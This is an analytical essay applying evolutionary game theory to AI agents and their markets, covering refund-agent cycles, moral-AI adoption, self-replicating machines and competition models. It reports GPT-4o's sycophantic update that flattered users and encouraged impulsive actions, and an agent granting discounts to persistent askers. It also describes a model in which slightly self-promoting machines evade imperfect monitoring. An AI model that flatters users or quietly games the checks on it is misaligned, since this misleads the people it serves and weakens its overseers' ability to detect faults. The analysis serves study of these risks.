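OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

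The update then passed a second round of selection. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account of the episode, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and underestimated what users want over longer periods.

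An agent can be both generous and sycophantic. Claudius, the vending agent in Anthropic's office, gave discounts to people who kept asking for them. This rewards persistence, and the most persistent customers aren't necessarily the most likely to buy again. An agent that decides refunds by whether the product was faulty, rather than by how much the customer complains, may get worse ratings and still earn more goodwill.

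To tell generosity from flattery, a deployer would have to look beyond ratings at how customers act once they know what they got, such as whether they keep the product and buy again. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was so strong. If a shop's agent flattered customers only slightly, it might get good ratings for a year before the shop noticed that fewer of them were coming back.

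## Agent designs and human exploiters adapting to each other

The customer-value example in the previous section assumed that a shop's refund policy doesn't affect how many exploiters there are, but over a few years it probably would. When many shops use lenient agents, inventing a fault pays well, so more people try it. Once exploiters become common, shops switch to stricter agents, and inventing faults stops paying.

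The replicator equations in the earlier sections describe one population whose members meet and copy each other. This fits purchasing agents, but not shops and customers. Shops choose agent designs and copy other shops. Customers choose whether to exploit the agents, and they copy other customers, perhaps from tips on a forum. A shop can't earn more by copying a customer who invents faults, so the model needs two populations, each with its own payoffs and strategy shares.

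### A refund game with two populations

Suppose each meeting pairs one deployer's agent with one customer at random, and neither side knows the other's type in advance.

| | Honest customer | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Generous agent | Deployer 4, customer 3 | Deployer 0, customer 5 |
| Self-protective agent | Deployer 3, customer 2 | Deployer 2, customer 1 |

A generous agent earns its deployer 4 instead of 3 from an honest customer because of goodwill. An exploiter gets only 1 from a self-protective agent because making a false claim takes effort and the claim fails.

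Let *x* be the share of agents that are generous and *y* the share of customers who exploit. A generous agent earns 4(1 − *y*) on average, and a self-protective one earns 3(1 − *y*) + 2*y*, or 3 − *y*. The difference is 1 − 3*y*. When a population has two types, a type's lead over the average is its lead over the other type multiplied by the other type's share, so the replicator equation for generous agents is

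*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 3*y*),

where *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes. Exploiters earn 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*, and honest customers earn 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*. The difference is 3*x* − 1, so

*y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 1).

Generosity spreads while fewer than a third of customers exploit, and exploitation spreads while more than a third of agents are generous. The only mixed state in which neither share changes is the one where a third of agents are generous and a third of customers exploit. Every deployer then earns 2.67 and every customer 2.33, whatever they choose.

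From any other mixed starting point, the market moves in a closed cycle, because the quantity *x*(1 − *x*)²*y*(1 − *y*)² stays constant. Its first part, *x*(1 − *x*)², grows at a rate of (1 − 3*x*)(1 − 3*y*), and its second part, *y*(1 − *y*)², grows at a rate of (3*x* − 1)(1 − 3*y*), so the two rates always cancel. The product is largest at the rest point, (1/3, 1/3), and falls to zero when either population has only one type, so the states with any given value in between form a loop around the rest point.

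For example, if a third of agents are generous and 10 per cent of customers exploit, the market passes through these four states and returns to the first:

| Generous agents | Exploiting customers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10% | Leniency is profitable, so generosity spreads |
| 65% | 33% | Exploitation overtakes the level that shops can afford |
| 33% | 65% | Strict agents replace generous ones, and exploitation stops paying |
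| 10% | 33% | Exploiters become rare enough for generosity to recover |

A survey could therefore find that generous agents had fallen from 65 to 10 per cent of the market even though competition wasn't removing them permanently.

Over a full cycle, both shares average exactly one third. The logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) changes at a rate of 1 − 3*y* and ends the cycle where it began, so 1 − 3*y* must average zero. The same argument applies to *x*. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) states that the average over a repeating cycle is also a rest point when there is one population. In the refund game, average payoffs over a cycle also equal those at the rest point.

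### Changing the payoffs

The rest point is therefore a guide to long-run averages even if the market never settles there. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time.

| Change | Generous agents | Exploiting customers | Deployers earn | Customers earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Exploiting a generous agent pays 6 instead of 5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.25 |
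| Goodwill raises a generous agent's payoff from 4 to 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| Exploiters get 0 instead of 1 from strict agents | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| An exploiter costs a generous agent 1 more | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 2.33 |

When exploiters stand to gain more, generosity falls and customers as a group end up worse off, but exploitation doesn't increase. More goodwill increases exploitation without increasing generosity, and deployers end up earning less than they did before.

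Two types in a population can both persist only if they earn the same. The share of exploiters therefore depends on the deployers' payoffs, because it has to make generous and strict agents equally profitable, while the share of generous agents depends on the customers' payoffs, because it has to make honesty and exploitation equally attractive.

The immediate effects are more intuitive. If goodwill rises while the market is at the original rest point, generous agents earn 3.33 at once and begin to spread, and the average deployer's earnings rise from 2.67 to 2.89. The gain turns into a loss only when exploiters respond.

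The predictions also assume that all customers have the same payoffs and will exploit whenever doing so gives them a higher payoff. If stronger guilt lowered the payoff from exploiting a generous agent from 5 to 4, as it might for some of the Japanese participants whom Karpus and colleagues studied, the predicted share of generous agents would be half, and exploitation would not fall. Guilt may instead stop some people from exploiting agents at all, however high the payoff. If more than two thirds of customers would never exploit, exploiters could not reach the one-third share at which generous agents lose their advantage, and generous agents would take over. Generous agents would also take over if the payoff from exploiting them were less than 3, because customers would then do better by being honest with either design.

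### Why no outcome is evolutionarily stable

In the original game, each of the four pairings in the payoff table gives one side a reason to switch. Customers do better by exploiting generous agents, and agents do better by being strict with exploiters. Once agents are strict, customers do better by being honest, and agents then do better by being generous again. The game therefore has no strict equilibrium.

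Selten (1978), in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, found that only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable in games where the two players always have different roles. The refund game therefore has no evolutionarily stable outcome.

The proof, which Geritz (2011) sets out in lecture notes, uses entrants that differ from residents in only one role. Suppose an alternative choice in that role would earn residents exactly as much as their present one, as is always the case in a mixed equilibrium. Entrants that choose the alternative earn as much as residents against everyone, including other entrants, because entrants and residents behave the same way in the other role. Evolutionary stability requires residents to earn strictly more than entrants, so the residents' behavior isn't evolutionarily stable.

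The earlier contest over a scarce part had a stable mixture because hawks met each other more often as they spread. In the refund game, agents never meet each other, so a generous agent's payoff falls only after customers have reacted to generous agents becoming more common. By then the market has moved past the rest point.

*Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) notes that, under replicator dynamics, no mixed rest point in a game of this kind can attract a population that starts nearby. But the exact cycles depend on the form of the equations. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) considers the Battle of the Sexes, a similar game between males and females. The standard equations give endless cycles, but if we divide each population's rate of change by its average payoff, the populations move towards the rest point.

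Another small change has the opposite effect. If deployers and customers in the refund game all reviewed their choices at once, every half unit of time, a small swing would grow by about 5 per cent at each review. The prediction that exploitation rises and falls after generosity does is therefore more reliable than the prediction that the two repeat the same cycle forever.

### When designs adapt faster than people

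Deployers can usually adjust faster than customers. If they adapt nine times as fast, which multiplies *x*′ by 9, the rest point doesn't move and the long-run averages stay at one third, but the cycle changes shape.

If a third of agents are generous and 25 per cent of customers are exploiters at the start, both shares would swing between 25 and 42 per cent when deployers and customers adapt at the same speed. If deployers adapt faster, the share of exploiters would still swing over the same range, but the share of generous agents would swing between 12 and 61 per cent. Faster adaptation by deployers therefore makes agents' treatment of customers vary more without reducing average exploitation.

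In the extreme case, deployers switch immediately to whichever design currently earns more. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys rules of this kind, called *best-response dynamics*, alongside the replicator equation. In the refund game, all deployers would become generous when exploitation fell below a third and strict when it rose above that, which would keep exploitation near a third.

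A platform that controlled every shop's agent could plan ahead and keep the generous share just below one third. Exploitation would then always pay slightly less than honesty, so exploiters would gradually disappear, and shops would earn an average of about 3.33 instead of 2.67. However, generous shops would earn 4 and strict ones only 3, so independent deployers would switch from strict to generous designs, and the exploiters would return.

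### When conditional designs enter

Now suppose a developer offers a conditional agent that recognises exploiters and is generous to everyone else. Checking claims costs 0.2 per customer, so the agent earns 3.8 from an honest customer and 1.8 from an exploiter. The honest customer gets 3 and the exploiter gets 1.

The conditional agent earns more than the unconditionally generous one when more than 10 per cent of customers exploit. Below that level, the checks cost more than they save. Customers, in turn, find exploitation worthwhile only if more than half of the agents are unconditionally generous and the rest are conditional. The market therefore cycles around a new rest point:

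| | Without conditional agents | With conditional agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally generous agents | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Conditional agents | none | 1/2 |
| Self-protective agents | 2/3 | none |
| Exploiting customers | 33% | 10% |
| Deployers earn | 2.67 | 3.6 |
| Customers earn | 2.33 | 3 |

Self-protective agents disappear because they would earn only 2.9. Every honest customer now gets generous treatment, but exploitation never ends. When exploiters become rare, deployers drop the checks to save money, and exploitation becomes profitable again.

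Cheaper checks would reduce exploitation further, since its average level is half the cost of a check, but less accurate checks would increase it. If conditional agents recognised only 80 per cent of exploiters and treated the rest as honest, exploitation would average 12.5 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of agents would have to be conditional. If they recognised fewer than half, exploiting them would earn more than honesty, so they could no longer deter anyone.

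### Preferences that evolve in several populations

The designs in the refund game are fixed behaviours. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model of evolving preferences to players from separate populations. Entrants may appear in several populations at once. If the entrants in any one population earn less than its residents, the entrants in every population fail, because the others lose the partners they relied on.

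When preferences are visible, stable outcomes must be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In the refund game, both sides earn more when a generous agent meets an honest customer than when a strict agent meets anyone. So no outcome with strict agents is stable when preferences are visible.

Tu and Juang also show that a cooperative outcome can be stable in a game with no strict equilibrium. Their example is a version of the Battle of the Sexes described by Richard Dawkins, whose payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order as the refund game. Their reasoning carries over to the refund game with two preferences:

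- Customers prefer honesty when they face a strict agent and are indifferent between honesty and exploitation when they face a generous one.
- Agents are indifferent between generosity and strictness towards a customer who is certain to be honest, and otherwise prefer to be strict.

Treating honest customers generously is then an equilibrium, and the agent is strict with customers who show any tendency to exploit it. This requires the agent to know each customer's disposition, and few support agents do.

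If preferences are hidden, stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria of the material game, as in a single population. But Tu and Juang prove that a fully mixed equilibrium can be stable, so the mixture of one third and one third can last if deployers' agents and customers are all payoff maximisers. If a few agents that are always generous enter the market, the resident agents can become slightly less generous, because they earn the same from either choice. Customers then face the same overall mixture, and nobody's payoff changes.

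This doesn't contradict Selten, whose entrants meet residents with fixed behaviour, but it requires behaviour to adjust much faster than preferences spread. An agent that constantly adjusted its leniency to the rate of false claims might meet this requirement, but one with a fixed refund rule would not.

Partial visibility has a different effect here than in a single population. Suppose a new claims procedure would raise the deployer's payoff from 5 to 10 and leave the customer's at 5, but both would get nothing if only one side used it. The old procedure isn't stable under full visibility, but Tu and Juang show that it can be when visibility is even slightly incomplete. Customers gain nothing from the new procedure, so even a small risk that only one side will use it can stop it from spreading. The deployer might therefore have to share the gain with its customers.

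With three populations, even an efficient strict equilibrium may be unstable, because entrants in two of them can gain together at the expense of the third. The no-return refunds on Chinese platforms had this structure, since platforms and shoppers benefited while merchants paid. Tu and Juang prove that an outcome is stable if every group of players would lower its total payoff by changing its behaviour.

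### When people copy AI agents

The agents in the refund game influence customers only through payoffs, but people might also copy an agent's behaviour. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, modelled this in a population that mixes AI agents with people who tend to imitate success. They compared *Samaritan* agents, which help everyone, with *discriminatory* agents, which help only those who cooperate.

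An earlier version, *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), gives the full equations. A person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies that role model with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × *gap*)),

where *gap* is the role model's payoff minus the person's own, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation.

Suppose a player who helps loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Among Samaritans, people who help always earn 1 less than people who don't. A defector still copies a helper with probability 0.475 when β is 0.1, but only 0.007 when β is 5. Samaritans therefore promote cooperation mainly by giving people more cooperators to copy. Discriminatory agents promote it by making cooperators earn more than defectors, which in this example requires these agents to make up more than half of the population. The table shows the long-run result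 in a very large population that starts with some people of each type.

| AI share of the population | Influence of payoffs | People who help, with Samaritans | People who help, with discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Weak (β = 0.1) | All | None |
| 20% | Strong (β = 5) | 0.2% | None |
| 60% | Weak (β = 0.1) | All | All |
| 60% | Strong (β = 5) | 1% | All |

Samaritans get everyone to cooperate if their share is at least 1 − e^(−β), which is 9.5 per cent in the weak case and 99.3 per cent in the strong one. Booker and colleagues also give a simplified formula whose value falls as β rises, but it doesn't follow from their longer one. Zimmaro and colleagues add that when people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation increases if people ignore how well the AI agents do.

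These results concern how AI agents change people. They don't show which agents would survive, because the AI share is fixed and no deployer drops an agent that loses money. In the last row of the table, a Samaritan would lose about 0.98 in each meeting with a person, so a deployer would have a strong reason to replace it. The main model also assumes that discriminatory agents recognise people's intentions perfectly.

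Copying is also less plausible between a shop and its customers. A customer can't imitate a refund agent's leniency, because she has no refunds to give. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the two roles. Proposers offer either 50 or 10 per cent of a sum, and receivers either accept any offer or insist on half. If a receiver rejects an offer, both get nothing. Each role has 100 people, who copy only others in the same role.

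AI proposers that always offered half had no effect when payoffs strongly influenced imitation. They gave people no reason to insist on half, because receivers who did so earned no more from them than receivers who would accept anything. AI receivers that insisted on half worked better, because they made low offers unprofitable. At the strongest selection that Song and colleagues tried, about 58 of these receivers brought both human populations to fair behaviour. The closest market equivalent of such a receiver would be a customer's own AI assistant that rejects bad terms.

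A discriminatory proposer, which offered half only to receivers who would reject a lower offer, needed fewer agents than either of the other designs when selection was strong. It would also be more profitable to deploy, since it keeps 90 per cent when it meets an undemanding receiver, while an unconditionally fair proposer always keeps 50 per cent. However, this design rewards people for refusing low offers. A refund agent that worked the same way would pay customers who were ready to leave and refuse equally honest customers who were not, until enough of them learned to insist.

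In practice, people may respond to more than their payoffs. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 people who could talk to an AI agent before playing. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, although they sometimes broke their promises to cooperate.

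## Formal models of competition between AI technologies

In the model by Booker and colleagues, the number of AI agents stays the same however badly they perform. Two other models let AI technologies become more or less common. In one, people choose which AI acts for them, and in the other, machines build copies of themselves. The AI that serves people better loses out in both, but for different reasons.

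### An AI that can only cooperate

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu imagine people who meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, each through an AI. A *moral AI* can only cooperate, while an *unconstrained AI* does whatever its user prefers. Neither costs anything. Some people are conditional cooperators and the rest are payoff maximisers, whom Ao and Wu call selfish. Everybody knows the share of each type, but nobody can see which type a counterpart is. Each meeting has three steps:

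1. Both people choose an AI at the same time.
2. Each sees which AI the other has chosen.
3. Anyone with an unconstrained AI decides whether to cooperate. A moral AI cooperates.

Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs of the running game and a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, so a conditional cooperator values that outcome at 6. Without AI, cooperation is again possible only if at least half of the population are conditional cooperators. Otherwise everyone earns 1.

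The moral AI lowers the threshold to one sixth. Suppose everyone defects and one conditional cooperator switches to the moral AI. Other conditional cooperators can see that she will cooperate, and they cooperate too, because they value mutual cooperation at 6 and exploiting her at 5. Selfish people defect and leave her with 0. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, she values the moral AI at 6*x* and the unconstrained one at 1, so she gains by switching when *x* is above 1/6.

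Not all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. Those who keep the unconstrained AI can cooperate with users of the moral AI and defect against everyone else, which protects them from selfish people. Adoption stops changing when the two AIs are worth the same to conditional cooperators. If *x* is 0.4, this happens when 70 per cent of conditional cooperators, or 28 per cent of the population, use the moral AI. The moral AI is then worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to them, and the unconstrained AI is worth 0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 1 = 2.4.

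Selection depends only on material payoffs, so the bonus is excluded. Conditional cooperators who adopt the moral AI earn 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and those who keep the unconstrained AI earn 1.56, for an average of 1.31. Selfish people earn 5 from each user of the moral AI and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 2.12.

| Conditional cooperators | Share of them using the moral AI | They earn | Selfish people earn |
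|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1/6 | none | 1 | 1 |

Selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators whenever the share of conditional cooperators is above one sixth. Selection therefore lowers that share to one sixth, and adoption of the moral AI falls to zero along the way. The same happens if the share starts above one half. Other equilibria exist in that range, including one in which conditional cooperators cooperate with everybody, but selfish people earn more in all of them.

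Without AI, a population with 40 per cent conditional cooperators would have stayed as it was, with everyone defecting. The moral AI makes both types better off for a while, but everyone ends up earning 1 again, and there are fewer conditional cooperators than before. The smaller share could matter if the rules later changed. For example, the trading platform's fine from the section on hidden dispositions could get conditional cooperators to cooperate at a share of 40 per cent, but not at one sixth.

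### Why the commitment fails

The moral AI solves the problem of mimics, because a selfish person who chooses it has to cooperate like anyone else. She would gain from choosing it if nobody else had it. At a share of 40 per cent, other people's conditional cooperation would earn her 1.2 instead of 1. But once more than 5 per cent of the population use the moral AI, she does better by not using it and exploiting those who do.

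The moral AI's weakness is that it cooperates with everyone, including counterparts that can still defect. Suppose a developer offered an AI that cooperated only with copies of itself. If nobody used the moral AI, users of this new AI would earn more than everyone else, like the entrants in the secret handshake. Selfish people would want it too, so both types would then earn the same, and selection between them would stop.

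Simulations of programs that can read each other's code support this reasoning. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) simulates eight such programs spreading according to their payoffs. Under full transparency, every population ended in full cooperation. In some populations, the only survivor was DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. In most, DupocBot coexisted with two other programs, one of which always cooperates. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

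Ao and Wu also assume that people's preferences change while the set of available AIs stays fixed. But preferences usually take years to spread through a population, while developers replace their AIs within months. A developer could therefore introduce a conditional AI long before the share of conditional cooperators had fallen far. This makes Ao and Wu's model more convincing as a warning about unconditional constraints than as a forecast.

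The model shows that a constrained AI can lose its users even if the constraint is valuable. Hendrycks expected competition to work against constrained AIs because they give up profitable actions. In this model, the constraint instead attracts users and then harms the kind of people who want it.

### Hidden, unreliable and refusable commitments

Suppose each person sees the other's AI only half of the time. The first conditional cooperator to adopt the moral AI then gets cooperation from other conditional cooperators in only half of their meetings, so she values the AI at 3*x* instead of 6*x* and adopts it only if *x* is above one third. If *x* starts at 40 per cent, selection stops at one third instead of one sixth.

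Lower visibility therefore leaves more conditional cooperators in the population, although visibility helped them in the earlier models. In those models, a conditional cooperator whose disposition was visible could still defect against a payoff maximiser. Here people see a constraint that prevents her from defecting. The calculation holds if people see each other's AI more than a third of the time. Below that, Ao and Wu have not worked out every equilibrium, but they show that selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators.

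An unreliable constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose that the moral AI fails 10 per cent of the time, leaving its user free to choose, and that her counterpart can't tell when this happens. If it fails when the counterpart has an unconstrained AI, the user defects, because most people with unconstrained AIs are selfish. She then earns 5 from a conditional cooperator who trusted the moral AI, and 1 instead of 0 from a selfish person. The first adopter now values the moral AI at 5.8*x* + 0.1, so the cutoff falls from 0.167 to 0.155. A slightly unreliable moral AI is more attractive to its users, so it stays in use longer and selection removes a few more conditional cooperators.

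Finally, Ao and Wu let people refuse to deal after they have seen each other's AI. If either refuses, both get a fixed payoff of more than 0 but less than 3. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone earns 3, and a selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would have nobody to exploit.

However, the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. Suppose refusing yields 0.5. Above a share of one sixth, the original pattern of exploitation is still an equilibrium. A user of the moral AI who meets an unconstrained counterpart has a one in six chance of facing a conditional cooperator, who would cooperate with her. She values that chance at 6/6 = 1, more than the 0.5 from refusing, so she accepts the deal and usually gets exploited.

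Selfish people can earn more than conditional cooperators even when nobody exploits anyone. If conditional cooperators make up 10 per cent of the population, there is an equilibrium in which they all use the moral AI and deal only with each other. They earn 3 from the tenth of their meetings that are with each other and 0.5 from the rest, an average of 0.75. Selfish people earn 1 from the nine-tenths of their meetings that are with each other and 0.5 from the rest, an average of 0.95.

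Selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators in any equilibrium of the model, because a selfish person can always choose the same AI and accept the same deals, then defect whenever she is free to. A right to refuse deals can therefore stop the decline of conditional cooperators but can't reverse it. A person who refuses a deal also does not get another match, so she can't look for a better partner, unlike people in Wang and Wu's model of partner choice.

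### Machines that build machines

In Ao and Wu's model, AI spreads only because people adopt it. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study machines that help produce more machines, and ask whether market prices can keep the machines working for people.

Each firm in the model runs one machine, made up of hardware and an AI. Production uses up the hardware, so the economy constantly needs new machines. The AI's code fixes how many new machines it builds before it turns the remaining output into goods for people. Each new machine gets an exact copy of that code. People can't change the code, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

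Suppose 100 machines share 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets *e* units produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output. Each machine then gets 1 unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output. An efficient machine uses one unit of output to build its replacement and turns the other into consumer goods. No other arrangement gives people more, because any extra machine would add less output than it takes to replace it. If machines, goods and electricity all cost 1 per unit, a firm pays 2 and earns 2 per machine, so it breaks even.

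Now suppose a copying error creates a machine that builds 1.1 new machines and makes only 0.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell its copies from other machines, the firm can sell them at the usual price, so it still earns 2 and has no reason to switch the machine off. But the faulty type grows by 10 per cent each generation, while efficient machines only replace themselves. If one machine in a thousand was faulty at the start, the two types would be equally common after about 73 generations.

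Whether prices can prevent this depends on what buyers know:

- **Buyers know every machine's code.** They can refuse to pay anything for a self-promoting machine. The firm in the example would then earn only 0.9 from its goods, less than it pays for electricity, so it would switch the machine off. The efficient outcome can be stable, but only if prices actually penalise such machines. If all machines still sold for 1, the faulty type would spread in full view.
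- **Buyers know nothing about the code.** The efficient outcome is unstable. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce nothing but machines.
- **Buyers get an imperfect signal.** The result is the same as if they knew nothing, however accurate the signal is.

In the example, the stable equilibrium has 300 machines. Each gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces 1 unit of output, all of which goes into replacing it, so nothing is left for people. An efficient machine that entered this economy would make no difference, because replacing it would also take its whole output.

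Hadfield and Koh point out that this case completely contradicts economists' usual expectation that competitive markets use resources efficiently even if every participant is selfish. Firms have no reason to correct the inefficiency, because they break even in both outcomes and only consumers lose.

### How a small bias escapes notice

Surprisingly, an almost perfect signal doesn't help. In the model, buyers see a reading of how many machines the seller's machine has built, with a random error of at most *a*. Efficient machines build one copy each, so a reading above 1 + *a* proves that a machine is faulty. But a machine that builds slightly more than one copy rarely gives such a reading, because the error would have to be close to its maximum.

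The table compares two kinds of error, assuming that the error is at most 0.1 and that buyers scrap all copies of any machine that reveals what it is. With tapering errors, the probability of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. With even errors, all sizes up to 0.1 are equally likely.

| Copies each machine builds | Caught, tapering errors | Surviving copies | Caught, even errors | Surviving copies |
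|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 | 10% | 0.918 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.960 |

With tapering errors, buyers eliminate the greedier machines, but the type that builds 1.01 copies still spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that some small bias always spreads in this way. If a machine builds *h* copies, at least *h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) of them survive on average, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. Raising *h* slightly above 1 increases this product because *G* barely falls.

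The proof requires the probability of a monitoring error to fall smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If errors of every size were equally likely, which the model rules out, every self-promoting machine in the table would die out. The theorem therefore depends on how the probability of errors changes near the maximum, as well as on monitoring being imperfect.

Better monitoring also slows the invasion but can't prevent it. With tapering errors of up to 0.1 and strict buyers, the fastest-growing faulty type gains about 0.5 per cent per generation and doubles in about 140 generations. If the maximum error were ten times smaller, the fastest type would gain about 0.005 per cent per generation and take nearly 14,000 generations to double. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient outcome is unstable, but they don't calculate how long the economy would take to leave it or trace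 its path to the outcome without consumption.

The model also assumes that machines copy their code exactly and that nobody can repair a faulty machine by updating it. In reality, a developer that found a fault could correct every machine that accepted its updates. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), commenting on an earlier draft, suggests three changes to the model. Machines might become more expensive to produce as they multiply, which would make further spread harder. People might offer machines better contracts instead of just destroying the faulty ones. Self-promoting machines might displace other machines instead of human consumption.

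On the other hand, some assumptions favour people, who can unplug any machine and face an AI that follows a single fixed rule. Ely and Szentes argue that a more complex AI would only have more ways to invade.

### Different kinds of selection

| | Ao and Wu | Ely and Szentes |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | People's preferences, which change the demand for each AI | The code that machines copy |
| What others observe | Which AI a counterpart uses | A signal of how many machines a machine has built |
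| Effect of better visibility | More cooperation at first, fewer conditional cooperators in the end | Slower invasion, and possible stability if visibility is perfect |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly conditional cooperators who chose the moral AI | Consumers |

Both models differ from competition between shops that deploy support agents. A profit-seeking shop is the selfish type in Ao and Wu's model, so it would not choose the moral AI unless others could refuse to deal with it. In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine's owner doesn't lose by running a self-promoting machine that buyers can't identify, but a shop whose agent gives away too much loses money and can usually replace the agent.

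Most importantly, neither model has deployers competing for customers who can leave. Ao and Wu match people at random, and consumers in the other model buy identical goods. A lenient agent can't attract or keep customers in either model, so neither model can be used to test whether the goodwill an agent earns by being generous makes up for what it gives away.

### Models in which users can choose

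*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes some of this competition. It considers firms that use the same provider's AI model and compete for sales. Safety accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, raise a firm's costs. Both the firms and the provider can pay for training that makes accidents rarer. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer firm also takes sales from its rivals.

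For example, suppose two firms each earn 57.6 if neither does safety training, which costs 22. With one set of values in Tsoy's formula, and ignoring the provider's fees, a firm that trains alone ends up with 64.0 and its rival with 51.4. If both train, each ends up with 56.4. Both therefore choose to train, although both would earn more if neither did. Competition favours the more careful agents in this example because care lowers the firm's own costs. It would favour generous agents in the same way only if generosity also earned the firm more than it cost. The provider, however, may invest too little in safety, because the firms keep part of the gain from its work.

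Users have more power in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Several AI providers with different aims compete for a user, who tests all their AIs and then uses only the best. In equilibrium, she does nearly as well as she would with an AI that fully shared her aims, provided that some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to hers. For example, several medical AIs might each favour a different company's drugs but otherwise aim for the best treatment. If these biases cancel out in the average, competition for the doctor pushes the AIs towards good advice.

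This model has no selection among dispositions, because the providers' aims never change. It also requires the user to know how well each AI would serve her before she chooses one. A shop's customers seldom know this about its refund agent.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) lets users switch between two AI agents over time. One agent seeks its users' approval, while the other, more careful agent tries to minimise harm, even if this means questioning or refusing a request. Under certain conditions, the careful agent takes over once its share of users passes a critical level, but below that level users drift back to the approval-seeking one. The result requires users to recognise afterwards that a request went badly and to tell each other about it, so it applies poorly to a flattering shop assistant whose customers never find out that they overpaid. The model also leaves out the deployer's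 profit, so it can't show whether a firm could afford to keep offering the careful agent until it reached the critical level.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users' habits and developers' choices as evolving together, and also lets users stop using AI altogether. Suppose a developer earns 4 from a user who adopts its product, safety costs 1, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.5. If users never check, an unsafe product earns 3.5 per round and a safe one earns 3. If users check and leave after the first of ten rounds, the unsafe product averages only 0.35 per round.

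But when almost all products are safe, users save money by not checking, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used products last when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. Each game pairs one user with one developer, so a user who leaves cannot switch to a safer rival and gets nothing from then on. Developers therefore cannot win users from rivals by treating them better.
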